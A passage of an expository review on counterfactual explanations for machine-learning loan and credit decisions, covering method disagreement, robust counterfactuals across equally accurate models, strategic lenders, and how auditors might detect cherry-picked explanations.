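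It also ignores the size of a change. In the Adult example, GeCo changed a statistical weight in the woman's record from 195,693 to 195,695, and this counts as much as changing her race. The share of features that could be included ranged from about 20 to 100 percent across data sets. Brughmans and colleagues describe this variation as seemingly random, since neither the number of features nor the accuracy of the model explained much of it, but their tables suggest that the type of feature matters. With random forests, the share was above 90 percent for nine of the ten data sets made up entirely of numbers, and no higher than 60 percent for any of the 14 made up entirely of categories. Ignoring the size of changes may explain this difference. Two people can easily have the same marital status but will rarely have exactly the same income, so a method that borrows values from real records will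 change nearly every number at least slightly.

The plausibility methods gave the provider more features to include than the closeness methods did, which Brughmans and colleagues attribute to the plausibility methods' longer explanations. There were also six plausibility methods and only four closeness methods, and adding a method can only increase the share of features the provider can include. In pairwise comparisons, the closeness methods disagreed more with one another than with the plausibility methods, because short lists of features are less likely to overlap.

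The type of model made hardly any difference to the amount of disagreement, though the two models' counterfactuals may still have differed. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) compared the counterfactuals of two different models that made the same decision about a typical person in the German credit data. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals for one model also worked for the other.

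Several of the 40 data sets also look like copies of one another. The "diabetes" and "pima" sets have the same number of records and features and the same balance of outcomes, and so do "chess" and "kr_vs_kp". Four of the ten counterfactual methods are versions of NICE, which Brughmans and Martens helped develop. Neither fact casts much doubt on the main result, since leaving features out was easy on every data set and closely related methods should, if anything, agree more.

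### When the choice does harm

Having more explanations can be useful. Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings, where everyone wants the same thing, from adversarial ones, where interests conflict. A team debugging its own model benefits from seeing many counterfactuals, because each may expose a different fault. A bank that has refused someone a loan knows that the person might use the explanation to challenge the decision, so it has a reason to pick one that offers little help with a challenge. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person in the German credit data, and they argue there is no principled way to choose among them.

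An organization can be in both situations on the same day, and no industry belongs entirely to either. Bordt and colleagues consider medical diagnosis somewhat cooperative. But Goethals and colleagues note that a hospital may profit from expensive treatments while an insurer prefers cheap ones, so each could favor explanations that support the treatment it wants.

Goethals and colleagues describe several other motives. A company could hide discrimination or shift the blame for an accident. It could also sell advertising, for example by telling a rejected job applicant that knowing the programming language Python would have helped, then showing an ad for a Python course. Or it could discourage unwanted customers by suggesting large or impossible changes to them and easy ones to everyone else. These are scenarios, and the paper does not document a company doing any of them.

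Many people probably choose a method for more ordinary reasons. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods of various kinds. When asked why they had picked a method, 53 percent cited ease of implementation or good documentation, 47 percent cited popularity, and only 29 percent cited support from rigorous research. But a method chosen for convenience can hide a feature just as well as one chosen deliberately, and the person who receives the explanation can't tell why the method was chosen.

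Bordt and colleagues conclude that an outside examiner should ignore the provider's explanations and test the model directly. Even to check that an explanation is true, the examiner must be able to run the model on inputs of her choice, and with that access she can test for discrimination herself. This is sound advice for finding out whether the decisions are fair, but it would miss the company that discourages unwanted customers. That company's model can be fair while the company discriminates in which explanations it gives to whom, so the examiner would have to compare the explanations that different groups received. Testing the model also doesn't tell an applicant how to get a loan next time.

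### Letting a ranking decide

If the problem is that a person chooses the method, a fixed rule could replace that choice. *A multi-criteria approach for selecting an explanation from the set of counterfactuals* (Stępka, Lango and Stefanowski, 2024) proposes running many methods and selecting from the pooled results in three steps.

1. Remove counterfactuals that do not change the decision or that alter features people cannot change.
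2. Remove any counterfactual that another one matches or beats on every criterion and beats on at least one.
3. Imagine an ideal counterfactual with the best score on every criterion, and choose the real one closest to it.

The comparison uses three criteria. Proximity is the counterfactual's distance from the actual case. Feasibility is its average distance to the nearest cases in the training data. Discriminative power is the share of those nearest cases that the model puts in the same class as the counterfactual.

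In the paper's example, nine methods produced 82 counterfactuals for a 24-year-old man from the Adult data. Five did not change the decision, and 18 altered his race, sex or country of birth. The second step reduced the remaining 59 to 13, and the third chose one that changed only his capital gains, from 0 to 17,327.

The first step is reasonable if the aim is advice, but it can hide discrimination, as a constraint on race would have done for the law students. It removed 18 counterfactuals for altering a fixed feature, and 17 of them had changed the man's race. Some may have done so only because the method took values from another person's record, as WIT does. The list of fixed features is also a matter of judgment. Stępka and colleagues treat age as fixed in data on criminal reoffending but not in the Adult data.

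Users don't have to supply weights in the third step. Stępka and colleagues present this as an advantage because people find it hard to say how much each criterion matters. But leaving out weights amounts to weighting the criteria equally. They note that, in the version they prefer, choosing the counterfactual closest to the ideal is the same as putting the three scores on a common scale and adding them up.

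To see how much this can matter, suppose the three single-feature counterfactuals for the loan applicant in the first section have the following invented scores, where 0 is best and 1 is worst. No counterfactual beats another on every criterion, so all three remain after the second step.

| Counterfactual | Proximity | Feasibility | Discriminative power | Equal weights | Proximity counts double | Proximity counts half |
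|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income of 42 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 | **1.4** | 1.1 |
| Debt of 4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | **1.0** | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 5 years in the job | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.0 | **0.65** |

The explanation with the lowest total ranks first, and each one ranks first under one of the three weightings. Changing how the scores are put on a common scale would similarly change which one ranks first.

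Stępka and colleagues tested how well their choice holds up under other weights by simulating users with 136 different weightings of the three criteria. On the Adult data, their rule gave better results than any single method for about 85 percent of these users. It did worse mainly when a user put almost all the weight on one criterion. This is good evidence that the rule finds a decent compromise between the three criteria. But the weightings didn't include how many features a user would have to change. On the German credit data, the rule's explanations changed about six features on average, compared with two for DiCE.

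People may not share any single set of weights. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) reports a pilot study with 20 scenarios that compared explanations chosen by ordinary distance with those chosen by a distance that gave features fixed weights. Participants picked the weighted option only 36 percent of the time, partly because the weights did not match each person's own, according to the paper.

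A ranking like this seems most useful if the lender has to commit to it in advance. If a lender had to publish its methods, criteria and weights beforehand and apply them to everyone, it could not switch methods for a particular applicant, and an auditor could rerun the procedure. But the lender would still design the procedure, and could try several versions before publishing one to see which features tended to appear in the explanations.

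### No agreed standard in 2026

Stefanowski, who co-wrote the multi-criteria proposal, reviewed the field two years later in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026). He concludes that there is still no well-defined, unified way to evaluate explanations. For counterfactuals, he sees no clear guidelines on which measure to use beyond checking that the decision changes. Papers that introduce a method generally show that it does better than older ones on selected measures, and many of the measures conflict. He recommends a wider range of measures and more and better user studies. He also writes that the multi-criteria approach fits the human perspective, although the 2024 experiments involved no people and left that question to future research.

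Researchers have put far more work into new methods than into deciding what the methods should achieve. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 papers on explanation from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. The model classified 77 percent as proposing a new method and 11 percent as containing a formal definition of what an explanation should do. The researchers checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 88 percent of them.

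Better benchmarks would solve part of the problem. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) argues that studies use such different data, models and definitions that their rankings of methods are unstable. Its software runs 14 methods on 18 data sets under the same conditions. The results can show which method does best on a given measure, but not which measure should count most. The benchmark also depends on some disputed choices. For instance, it scales every numerical feature to run from 0 to 1, which determines how large a change in income counts as equal to a given change in years in a job.

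Brughmans and colleagues considered giving people all the counterfactuals, which could overwhelm them and reveal the company's model, or merging several into one, which would require choosing another method. For now they prefer that companies document how they arrived at their explanations and submit the documentation to a third party, who would judge whether the company had considered the recipient's interests. The third party could check that a bank had followed its own procedure. But if the bank had chosen DiCE and told the refused applicant about other investments, the third party would have no agreed standard for deciding whether the bank should have used SEDC and mentioned the bank account instead.

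## Equally accurate models with different counterfactuals

The methods above all explain a model already chosen, but the same records usually support many other models that are about equally accurate. Ganesh and colleagues trace these alternatives to the developer's choices. Some choices are intentional, such as adding a term to the training objective to make a model fairer. Others follow convention, such as using a neural network because most people do, and some are arbitrary, such as the random seed that sets the starting point of training.

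The Rashomon set here means all models whose error is within a stated margin of the best model's error. If the best model misjudges 20 percent of past borrowers and the margin is one percentage point, the set contains every model that misjudges at most 21 percent. Ganesh and colleagues note that much of the formal work covers only one kind of model or one fixed data set, and so leaves out choices such as how to clean the data.

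### A second rule for the same applicant

Suppose a second rule fits the bank's records exactly as well as the first. It computes

0.25 × income − debt + 2 × years,

and approves the loan when the score is at least 7.5. Both rules are versions of a single formula, which approves when

w × (income − 30) − debt + 2 × years

is at least zero. The weight w is 0.5 in the first rule and 0.25 in the second. The rules agree about everyone who earns 30,000 euros. The first is more lenient toward people who earn more than that, and the second toward people who earn less. They can be equally accurate if the mistakes that one makes about high earners balance those that the other makes about low earners.

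Our applicant earns 30,000, so both rules refuse the loan and both put the application six points short. They disagree about what would have been enough:

| Changed application | First rule | Second rule |
|---|---|---|
| Income of 42 | approve | refuse, 3 points short |
| Income of 54 | approve | approve |
| Debt of 4 | approve | approve |
| 5 years in the job | approve | approve |
| Income of 36 and debt of 7 | approve | refuse, 1.5 points short |

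Suppose the bank tells the applicant that an income of 42 would have been enough, then switches to the second rule while the applicant looks for better-paid work. The applicant could raise their income to 42 and still not get the loan.

Under the standard-deviation scaling, the nearest counterfactual was an income of 42, at a distance of 0.40. If the counterfactual has to work under both rules, income must rise to 54, at a distance of 0.80. Reducing the debt to 4 is only 0.67 away, so it becomes the nearest counterfactual. Under the other two scalings, the nearest counterfactual stays the same because it already worked under both rules.

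### The cost of satisfying two models

Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, call the extra cost of satisfying a second model the "cost of negative surprise". They measure it by dividing the average cost of satisfying one model by the average cost of satisfying both, so a ratio of 1 means the second model adds no cost. For our applicant alone, under the standard-deviation scaling, the cost is 0.40 for one model and 0.67 for both, so the ratio is about 0.6.

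They also prove an upper bound on how much people must change to satisfy both models, averaged over everyone whom at least one model refuses. The proof assumes that a person whose score falls only slightly short of the cutoff does not need a very large change to be approved. The bound depends on how often each model is wrong about the people it refuses, how far below the cutoff those people score, and how much the two models' scores differ for the same person. It does not depend directly on overall accuracy, so two pairs of equally accurate models can have very different bounds.

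Pawelczyk and colleagues conclude that the nearest counterfactual of a single model understates how much people may have to change. The bound alone does not show this, because the change required could be well below it. The loan example supports the conclusion more directly and also shows a weakness of comparing scores. The two rules give our applicant the same shortfall, so the gap between their scores is zero, yet satisfying both requires two-thirds more change than satisfying the first. The gap compares the models' scores for people as they are now, but the models may disagree about those people once they make the changes a counterfactual recommends.

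Pawelczyk and colleagues trained linear models and random forests on two credit datasets. They generated counterfactuals for one model and checked whether these also worked for other models with error rates within 0.05 of the first model's, a fairly generous margin. Two of their three methods for generating counterfactuals searched for the smallest change. The third, their own, used a neural network trained on real records to keep its suggestions close to real cases.

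The third method's counterfactuals remained valid after a change of model more often in every comparison except one, on one of the data sets when the model changed from a random forest to a linear one. These counterfactuals also required larger changes, measured by how many percentiles a person would have to move on each feature.

One refused applicant in the data suggests why. This person was 36 and had made three payments 30 to 59 days late and four more than 90 days late, but none 60 to 89 days late. A method that looked for the smallest change suggested one fewer payment 30 to 59 days late and two more 60 to 89 days late, which is one more late payment overall. The third method suggested no late payments at all. The smallest change depends on a quirk in one model's weights, which another model may not share. The third method's suggestion describes a reliable borrower, and most models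 that are accurate will approve reliable borrowers because the training data contain many of them.

### An ellipsoid of models

A counterfactual that works for a handful of models may still fail for others in the Rashomon set, which may be infinite. *ElliCE*, from February 2026, replaces the set with a simpler shape, so that one calculation can check a counterfactual against every model in that shape.

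The method starts from the best model it can train. Slightly changing that model's weights in some directions quickly increases the loss, the measure of error that training minimizes, while changes in other directions hardly affect it. The Hessian matrix, H, measures how steeply the loss rises in each direction, and the method uses it to approximate the Rashomon set by an ellipsoid around the best model. The ellipsoid is narrow in directions where the data determine the weights precisely and long where they don't.

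For a changed input x, the lowest score that any model in the ellipsoid gives is

best model's score − √(2ε × xᵀH⁻¹x),

where ε is the margin of extra loss that the set allows. The second term is a penalty for uncertainty. The search then looks for the input closest to the actual one whose lowest score still reaches the cutoff.

The loan formula gives a version with one uncertain weight. Suppose the best value of w is 0.375 and every value from 0.25 to 0.5 stays within the margin. In one dimension the ellipsoid is just this interval, and the lowest score is

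0.375 × (income − 30) − 0.125 × |income − 30| − debt + 2 × years.

An income of 46 would be enough for the best model, since 0.375 × 16 makes up the missing 6 points. But the penalty is 2, so some model in the interval would still output a refusal. At an income of 54, the gain is 9 and the penalty is 3, which leaves exactly the 6 points needed. Reducing the debt to 4 has no penalty, because all the models give debt the same weight. If the interval extended down to zero, no income would be high enough for every model, and the search would have to change something else.

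The method guarantees that every model in the ellipsoid approves the changed application. How far this guarantee extends to the real Rashomon set depends on how well the ellipsoid fits that set. The fit is exact for linear models trained on squared error with a standard penalty on large weights, and approximate for the logistic loss used in the experiments. For neural networks, the method varies only the last layer and freezes the others, so the guarantee does not cover a network retrained from a new random seed, which can differ in every layer. *ElliCE* acknowledges that its analysis of neural networks captures only models near the original.

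*ElliCE* also proves that, for linear models and straight-line distance, there is at most one nearest counterfactual that works across the ellipsoid. It presents this as an answer to the problem of having many explanations, but the uniqueness comes from fixing the distance, since a single linear model also has only one nearest counterfactual under that distance.

### How well the advice held up

The experiments compared the ellipsoid method on nine data sets with four other methods for finding counterfactuals that survive model changes. A counterfactual passed the test if every model in a collection of near-optimal models gave it the desired decision. Each collection came from retraining with new random seeds, adding random noise to the weights, or pushing the weights in a harmful direction until the loss reached its limit.

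The table shows results for neural networks in this last test, with the loss limit set 10 percent above the original loss. Each cell gives the share of counterfactuals that worked under every model and their average straight-line distance from the actual case. The interval method protects against any change in the weights up to a fixed size. T:Rex gives probabilistic guarantees against naturally occurring changes, so this test is more demanding than the conditions its guarantees cover.

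| Data | Ellipsoid method | Interval method | T:Rex |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO home-equity credit | 100% at 5.06 | 96% at 5.70 | 0% at 2.77 |
| German credit | 100% at 4.00 | 100% at 3.99 | 99% at 4.23 |
| Australian credit | 95% at 2.51 | 100% at 3.29 | 94% at 2.82 |
| COMPAS, criminal reoffending | 43% at 1.79 | 78% at 2.31 | 0% at 0.60 |

On the FICO data, the ellipsoid method beat the interval method on both measures, and on the German data the three methods hardly differed. On the Australian data, the interval method's counterfactuals worked slightly more often but were about 30 percent further away. The ellipsoid method did poorly on the reoffending data, where only 43 percent of its counterfactuals worked. Adding a larger stabilizing term to the Hessian raised that share to almost 100 percent, but made the method do worse on the German data.

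A counterfactual has to change the input more if it must work for a wider range of models. On the FICO data, the ellipsoid method's counterfactuals were an average distance of 3.53 from the original input when they only had to work for retrained networks, and 5.06 when they had to work under the harmful changes, an increase of 43 percent. In the retraining test, T:Rex's counterfactuals were closer, at 3.12, but only 83 percent of them worked for all the retrained networks. *ElliCE* proves that for linear models the distance always grows as the margin grows, so some of this increase is unavoidable.

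The method's counterfactuals can still fail after retraining. On data about Parkinson's disease, only 61 percent of the counterfactuals from the version with the larger stabilizing term worked for every retrained network, compared with 58 percent of T:Rex's.

In one example from the German data, a 44-year-old had asked to borrow 10,127 marks over 48 months. The first robust counterfactual reduced this to 7,584 marks over 37 months and raised the applicant's age to 54. When the search could no longer change age and other fixed features, the result was 7,073 marks over about 35 months and a registered telephone. The second counterfactual is better advice, although the telephone is an odd requirement.

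### Letting the models vote

A bank could also keep several models and combine their decisions, usually by majority vote. It then has to decide which models' counterfactuals to report. Jiang, Rago and colleagues (2025), in *Argumentative Ensembling for Robust Recourse under Model Multiplicity*, give an example with five models, three of which refuse an applicant. Each of the three has a counterfactual that fails under at least one of the other two. The bank can report all three, which means giving advice that some of its own models would reject, or report only counterfactuals that work under all three models, which leaves none.

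Their alternative chooses the models and the counterfactuals together, using a formal theory of argument. Each model and each counterfactual counts as an argument.

1. Two models conflict if they disagree about the applicant, and a model conflicts with a counterfactual that doesn't work for it.
2. Each model and its own counterfactual support each other.
3. If the bank prefers some models, for example because they are more accurate or simpler, the preferred side of a conflict can attack the other but not the reverse. Equally preferred arguments attack each other.
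4. The method looks for groups of arguments that have no internal conflicts and can answer every attack from outside. It returns the largest such group, or picks one at random if several are equally large.

In the example, the largest group contains the two models that approve the applicant, along with their counterfactuals, so the applicant gets the loan even though three of the five models would refuse it. Jiang and colleagues accept this so that the explanations work for all the chosen models. They report that the method did not harm predictive performance on three data sets.

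The drawback seems serious for an individual decision. Because the method treats approvals and refusals alike, it could refuse someone whom most of the models would approve, if the refusing models had more compatible explanations. That person would get advice that works for every model behind the refusal, but would probably rather have been approved. When two groups are the same size, the outcome can depend on chance.

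*Counterfactual Explanations Under Model Multiplicity and Their Use in Computational Argumentation* (2025) takes a more modest approach. It leaves the decision alone and classifies counterfactuals by how many models they work for. The strongest type requires that all the models agree about the original application and that the counterfactual's proposed change alters every model's decision. A weaker type also requires full agreement about the original, but the change needs to work for only some models. The weakest type requires only that some group of models agrees about the original and that the change works for every model in that group. The paper describes argumentative ensembling as in the spirit of this weakest type.

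With the two loan rules, a debt of 4 is a counterfactual of the strongest type, and an income of 42 is one of the second type. The paper also defines a measure that counts the groups of models in which a change works for every model in the group. The empty group is included by convention, so an income of 42 scores 2 and a debt of 4 scores 4.

These labels could help someone decide whether stronger advice is worth the extra effort. In the paper's medical example, three clinicians judge a patient's health from the same past cases but prioritize different symptoms. Disregarding one past case would change two clinicians' conclusions, but changing all three conclusions would require disregarding two cases. A loan applicant might similarly prefer an easier change that satisfies most of a bank's models. But the labels depend on which models the bank includes, so adding one that nobody would use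 could turn strong advice into weak advice.

### Choosing a model for what it lets the bank say

If the bank can choose between the two loan rules, it can also choose what its explanation mentions, even if it has committed to the standard-deviation scaling and always reports the nearest counterfactual. With the first rule, it tells the applicant that an income of 42 would have led to approval. With the second, it tells the applicant that a debt of 4 would have, because income would have to rise to 54, which is a larger change on that scale. Only the explanation that mentions debt would help the applicant notice that the bank had overstated it.

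Neither explanation is false, and the bank has followed its published procedure in both cases. An auditor who recomputes the nearest counterfactual for the rule in use will find nothing wrong. To discover that the bank had a choice, the auditor would have to train alternative models on the bank's records or see the models the bank rejected, which it may leave out when describing its procedure. Choosing between the two rules is also harder to object to than deliberately training a model to mislead, since both rules are honest attempts to predict repayment. A bank might even have picked the first rule because of a random seed, without looking at its explanations.

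Requiring explanations to work across the Rashomon set reduces this freedom. If an explanation must satisfy both rules, the bank tells the applicant about debt whichever rule it uses. But the bank, or a regulator, still has to set the margin. Under the standard-deviation scaling, income remains the nearest change as long as w is above 0.3 in every model in the set. Once the set includes models with lower values, debt is nearer. A slightly wider margin could therefore change the explanation even if the model in use stays the same. *ElliCE* suggests starting with a margin of 10 percent above the original loss, or one that includes models within 5 percent of the original accuracy. These are reasonable rules of thumb, but a provider could try both and keep the one it prefers.

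### Good advice and a true account

Someone who may spend years following an explanation has good reason to want one that will still work if the model changes. For this purpose, it doesn't matter much if following it means doing more than the current model requires. The applicant who reaches an income of 54 will get the loan under either rule.

However, "an income of 54 would have been enough" is a misleading explanation of the refusal if the bank used the first rule. The statement is true, but it overstates the required raise by 12,000 euros. "A debt of 4 would have been enough" is exact under both rules, so the applicant cannot learn from it which rule the bank used. An explanation that must hold for every model in the set cannot reveal a dependence found only in the model in use.

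Searching for robust counterfactuals, which reverse the decision across equally accurate models, can hide evidence of discrimination. Suppose a bank's model penalizes applicants of one race, while some equally accurate models ignore race. For an applicant just below the cutoff, changing only the recorded race might reverse the bank's decision, which would be strong evidence for a complaint. But the search would discard this counterfactual because it doesn't change the decisions of the models that ignore race. This would happen even if the bank didn't intend to hide the evidence and never set the search to keep race fixed.

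A robust explanation may also leave out that another model would have approved the application as it stood. Suppose an applicant has an income of 20, a debt of 5 and four years in the job. The first rule gives a score of 13 and refuses, while the second gives 8 and approves. The bank could truthfully say that both rules would have approved with one more year in the job. An applicant who wants to contest the refusal would learn more from being told that an equally accurate rule would have approved the loan today. The strongest type of counterfactual in the 2025 definitions does not apply here, because it requires all the models to agree about the original application. The ellipsoid method does not require this and would return its advice with no indication that the models disagree.

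A bank could avoid much of this by separating its advice from its explanation of the decision. It could advise our original applicant that a debt of 4 should lead to approval even if the bank changes its model, and explain that the rule it used would also have approved them with an income of 42.

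## A lender that withholds counterfactuals and an auditor who looks for it

Even a lender that has settled on one model can choose among many true counterfactuals, and an outsider may want to know whether it chose honestly. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, asked how much an auditor could find out. They begin with an invented case in which Bob's model refuses Alice a loan. Bob tells her that she would have got it with 10,000 euros more income and two more years of work. She gets a raise, applies again two years later and gets the loan. But Bob had also found that the model would have approved her first application if she had been recorded as male. He had said he preferred explanations that change fewer features, so by his own rule he should have told her this. He withheld it because it showed that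 the decision depended on gender.

Alice has no reason to suspect anything, because Bob's explanation was true and his advice worked.

### Five candidates for one loan

Hinns and colleagues define a specification as the models a lender considers, the explanation methods it runs on them, and a rule for ranking the results. Running every method on every model gives the set of admissible explanations for an applicant. A lender cherry-picks if it reports any explanation from this set other than the top-ranked one. Each random seed counts as a separate method, since a search that depends on chance would otherwise have no single output to rank. The specification also needs a fixed way to break ties.

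Their worked example is a woman of 30 with a temporary job and an income of 25,000 euros. The model refuses her a loan, and the lender finds five valid counterfactuals:

| Candidate | Income | Gender | Job | Age | Features changed | Rank by features changed | Scaled distance | Rank by distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | 28,000 | male | temporary | 30 | 2 | 1 | 1.044 | 2 |
| e2 | 30,000 | female | permanent | 35 | 3 | 2 | 1.500 | 4 |
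| e3 | 26,000 | female | permanent | 31 | 3 | 3 | 1.025 | 1 |
| e4 | 35,000 | male | temporary | 32 | 3 | 4 | 1.470 | 3 |
| e5 | 30,000 | male | permanent | 35 | 4 | 5 | 1.803 | 5 |

If the lender ranks by sparsity, meaning the fewest features changed, e1 comes first and the applicant learns about gender's role in the decision. The next three candidates tie, and the lender lists them in the order of their labels, so e2 comes before e3 even though it requires a bigger raise and a longer wait.

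Suppose the lender reports e3 to avoid mentioning gender. If asked, it can say that it ranks by distance. It scales income and age to run from 0 to 1 across the applicant and the five candidates, counts a change of gender or job type as 1, and takes the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The distance is √(0.3² + 1²) = 1.044 for e1 and √(0.1² + 1² + 0.2²) = 1.025 for e3, so e3 comes first under a rule that many honest lenders might use. Hinns and colleagues call this kind of concealment "omittance", because the lender leaves out the rule it really used.

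The ranking by distance depends on the set of candidates and on how distance is measured. If e4 had required an income of 40,000 instead of 35,000, the income scale would have widened and e1 would have ranked first, with a distance of 1.020 against 1.022 for e3. A lender could therefore change which candidate ranks first by adding or dropping another that it never meant to report. If the lender added up absolute changes, as Wachter and colleagues recommend, e1 and e3 would tie at 1.3, and whether the applicant heard about gender would depend on the tie-breaking rule.

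An auditor would still need to check whether the model would refuse a woman who earns 28,000 and is otherwise the same. Candidate e1 changes both gender and income, so it doesn't show that gender mattered unless the model would refuse her. If the model would approve her, the change of gender was unnecessary, and the raise alone would be the sparsest explanation.

The definition compares the reported explanation with the lender's real ranking rule, but that rule could put every candidate explanation that changes gender last. A lender with this rule would always report its top-ranked explanation, so under the definition it would never cherry-pick. Hinns and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the specification is sound and that the lender fixed it without regard to the resulting explanations. They leave each field to decide what is sound and do not address whether a specification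 is fair. Someone therefore has to decide that this lender's rule was unacceptable before an auditor can accuse the lender of cherry-picking.

### A lender that ranks by its own profit

A lender can also be open about choosing explanations for its own benefit, as in *Decisions, Counterfactual Explanations and Strategic Behavior*, where the lender picks the explanation most likely to lead to repayment. In an example from real credit card data, an unmarried student under 25 wants to keep her card. The easiest advice for her to follow is to cut her latest bill from \$2,145 to \$2,003 and her months of high spending from four to two, which would lower her estimated risk of default from 16 to 13 percent. The lender prefers to tell her to cut the bill to \$1,750 and the months of high spending to one, which would lower the risk to 11 percent.

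The paper defends this choice by arguing that the harder advice probably leaves her better off in the long run. That is plausible for someone running up card debt. But the lender's formula counts only repayment, so any benefit to her is a side effect. A lender that published this rule and followed it would not be cherry-picking under the definition above.

The conflict grows when the lender chooses its decisions and explanations together. The paper proves that the most profitable policy can involve refusing people whom the lender could approve at a profit, because a refusal gives them a reason to improve. In an invented example from one of the proofs, a tenth of applicants always repay, eight-tenths repay half the time, and a tenth repay 40 percent of the time. Lending is worthwhile whenever the chance of repayment is above 10 percent. If the lender approves everybody, its average gain per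 applicant is 0.44. If it approves only the safest group and tells everyone else how to join it, which in the example they all do, the gain rises to 0.90. Nine in ten applicants are refused and given an explanation, although the lender would have profited by lending to them as they were.

This result assumes that following the advice makes people more likely to repay, which the paper acknowledges may be false. The experiments also showed a less deliberate harm. When the lender could use only 32 different explanations for all its credit card customers, the most profitable set favored people aged 25 to 59 and left out opportunities for people over 60 to improve. Requiring explanations for every age group spread improvement more evenly across them.

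People have limited protection against a lender like this. Vo, Chau and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* that following a counterfactual never leaves people worse off than doing nothing, as long as they know what the change would cost them and the lender keeps its word. They can decline if the promised result isn't worth the cost. An approximate account of how the model works doesn't offer this protection, because it can exaggerate the gain from a change. But people who follow a counterfactual may still do worse than they would have with different advice. Someone who values a loan at 1 might accept advice that costs 0.9, and gain 0.1, without knowing that other advice would have cost 0.2.

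A lender may also have reasons to give some applicants no advice. *To Give or Not to Give?* (Chen, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2025) models applicants who can either improve their finances or copy the details of somebody who was approved. Each explanation reveals an application that would only just pass, and people may share it online. In experiments on law school, income and credit data, as the lender gave advice to more people, a smaller share of them made real improvements and a larger share faked their details. A lender that cares only about profit therefore often withholds advice from many applicants, which often hurts disadvantaged groups more.

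The result depends on how easily people can fake their details, and a bank can check a payslip. Still, it shows that a lender can have a commercial reason to withhold explanations even if its model is fair. Chen and colleagues propose subsidies that make real improvement cheaper, such as free financial education. Large subsidies reduced the differences between groups, but small ones sometimes widened the gap in who improved, because they mostly helped people who needed only small changes anyway.

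### An auditor who can rerun everything

Hinns and colleagues tested detection on the Adult census data. In the first case, the auditor, Alice, receives the model, the code, the random seeds and the stated ranking rule. Bob explains a random forest's predictions for the first ten people in the test data. For each person, he runs the random version of DiCE with ten seeds, which gives ten candidates. He claims to report the nearest, but he avoids any that change sex, marital status or family relationship. Alice catches him by repeating the procedure and finding that some of his explanations are not the nearest of the ten.

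Bob is harder to catch if he claims to rank explanations by the number of features changed. This version of DiCE only weakly favors changing few features, and many candidates change the same number. For all ten people, Bob can find an explanation that avoids the sensitive features and changes as few features as any other candidate. Alice discovers the selection only when she checks the first 100 people and finds eight for whom he passed over an explanation that changed fewer features.

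Alice's chance of catching Bob depends heavily on how many people she checks. A random sample of ten from those 100 people would miss all eight about 42 percent of the time. If the same rate held in a large population, Alice would need to check about 36 people to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one case. Hinns and colleagues conclude that detection is severely limited in practice, but in this experiment an auditor with full access caught Bob under both rules once she had checked enough people.

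The harder problem is that Bob decides what counts as full access. Suppose he runs ten seeds in private, discards the runs that mention gender, and tells Alice only about the seed he kept. She reruns his code with that seed and gets exactly the explanation he reported. This shows that the stated procedure produces the explanation, but not that Bob ran nothing else. If 60 percent of runs for an applicant mention gender, and the runs are independent, Bob has a 92 percent chance of getting at least one that doesn't in five tries. He can do the same with models, settings and ranking rules, and even if Alice asks for everything, she can't tell whether she received it.

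### When the auditor does not know the seeds

An auditor often gets less than this. A lender may share its code without the seeds, or let the auditor query the model without revealing how it works. The auditor then has to judge whether the reported explanations look like they came from an honest search.

To see whether standard quality measures would help, Hinns and colleagues compared honest searches with searches that could not change sensitive features. They ran both kinds of search on the same 500 people 100 times, 50 times with different seeds for training the model and 50 times with different seeds for the counterfactual search. In 25 of the 100 pairs of runs, the restricted search changed fewer features on average than the honest one, even though it had fewer options.

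This can happen because the method replaces one randomly chosen feature with a value from another person's record, then tries two features, then three. It stops as soon as the decision changes, without looking for the best explanation. Ruling out features that seldom change the decision on their own can lead it to a short explanation sooner. The search seed also made more difference than the model seed, and switching to another version of DiCE made more difference than either. An auditor who sees a slightly worse average therefore can't tell whether the lender hid something or had an unlucky seed.

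These experiments used one data set and a method that relies heavily on chance, so detection might be easier with a method whose results vary less. They also tested only general measures of quality, which seem a poor way to look for missing features. An auditor could instead count how often sex, marital status and relationship appear in the reported explanations. If an honest search changed one of them for 1 percent of people, the chance of none appearing in 500 explanations would be about 0.7 percent. The auditor wouldn't need the seeds for this test, but would have to know roughly how often honest searches change those features.

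The lender could get around the count by letting a few such explanations through. It could also disclose that it excludes features people cannot change. The auditor would then at least know what the explanations leave out and could examine the model's treatment of gender separately.

### When there are only explanations to go on

Refused applicants, or a journalist working with them, might have no access to the model but could pool the explanations they received. Hinns and colleagues prove that if any model and any method are possible, nobody can show that an explanation was ranked first, because every conceivable explanation could come from some combination of model and method. In practice, computers store numbers with limited precision, so the number of possible explanations for one person is usually finite but enormous. Investigators could prove cherry-picking by finding a single better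 explanation, but to rule it out they would have to check every alternative, in the worst case one by one.

In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) reach a similar conclusion about methods such as Anchors, whose rules cover everyone within some region around the applicant. They conclude that groups of users can never audit such explanations in complex settings, and that an auditor needs more access to the model. To check a rule, an auditor needs the decisions for several people in its region, but with many features the regions can be extremely small. If a region contained one in 100,000 applicants, a pool of 10,000 would be unlikely to include anyone else to compare. Their proof does not cover counterfactuals, which make a claim about one changed application instead of a whole region.

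This difference gives recipients some protection against outright lies. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare a company that explains its decisions over the internet with a nightclub bouncer who turns someone away and gives a false reason, and they prove that a customer can't detect the lie from a single explanation. With a counterfactual, the customer can make the recommended change and apply again, so a lender that lies risks being exposed by anyone who follows its advice. A lender that cherry-picks doesn't run this risk because its advice works, as it did when Alice followed Bob's advice and got her loan.

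### Explanations that no simple model could produce

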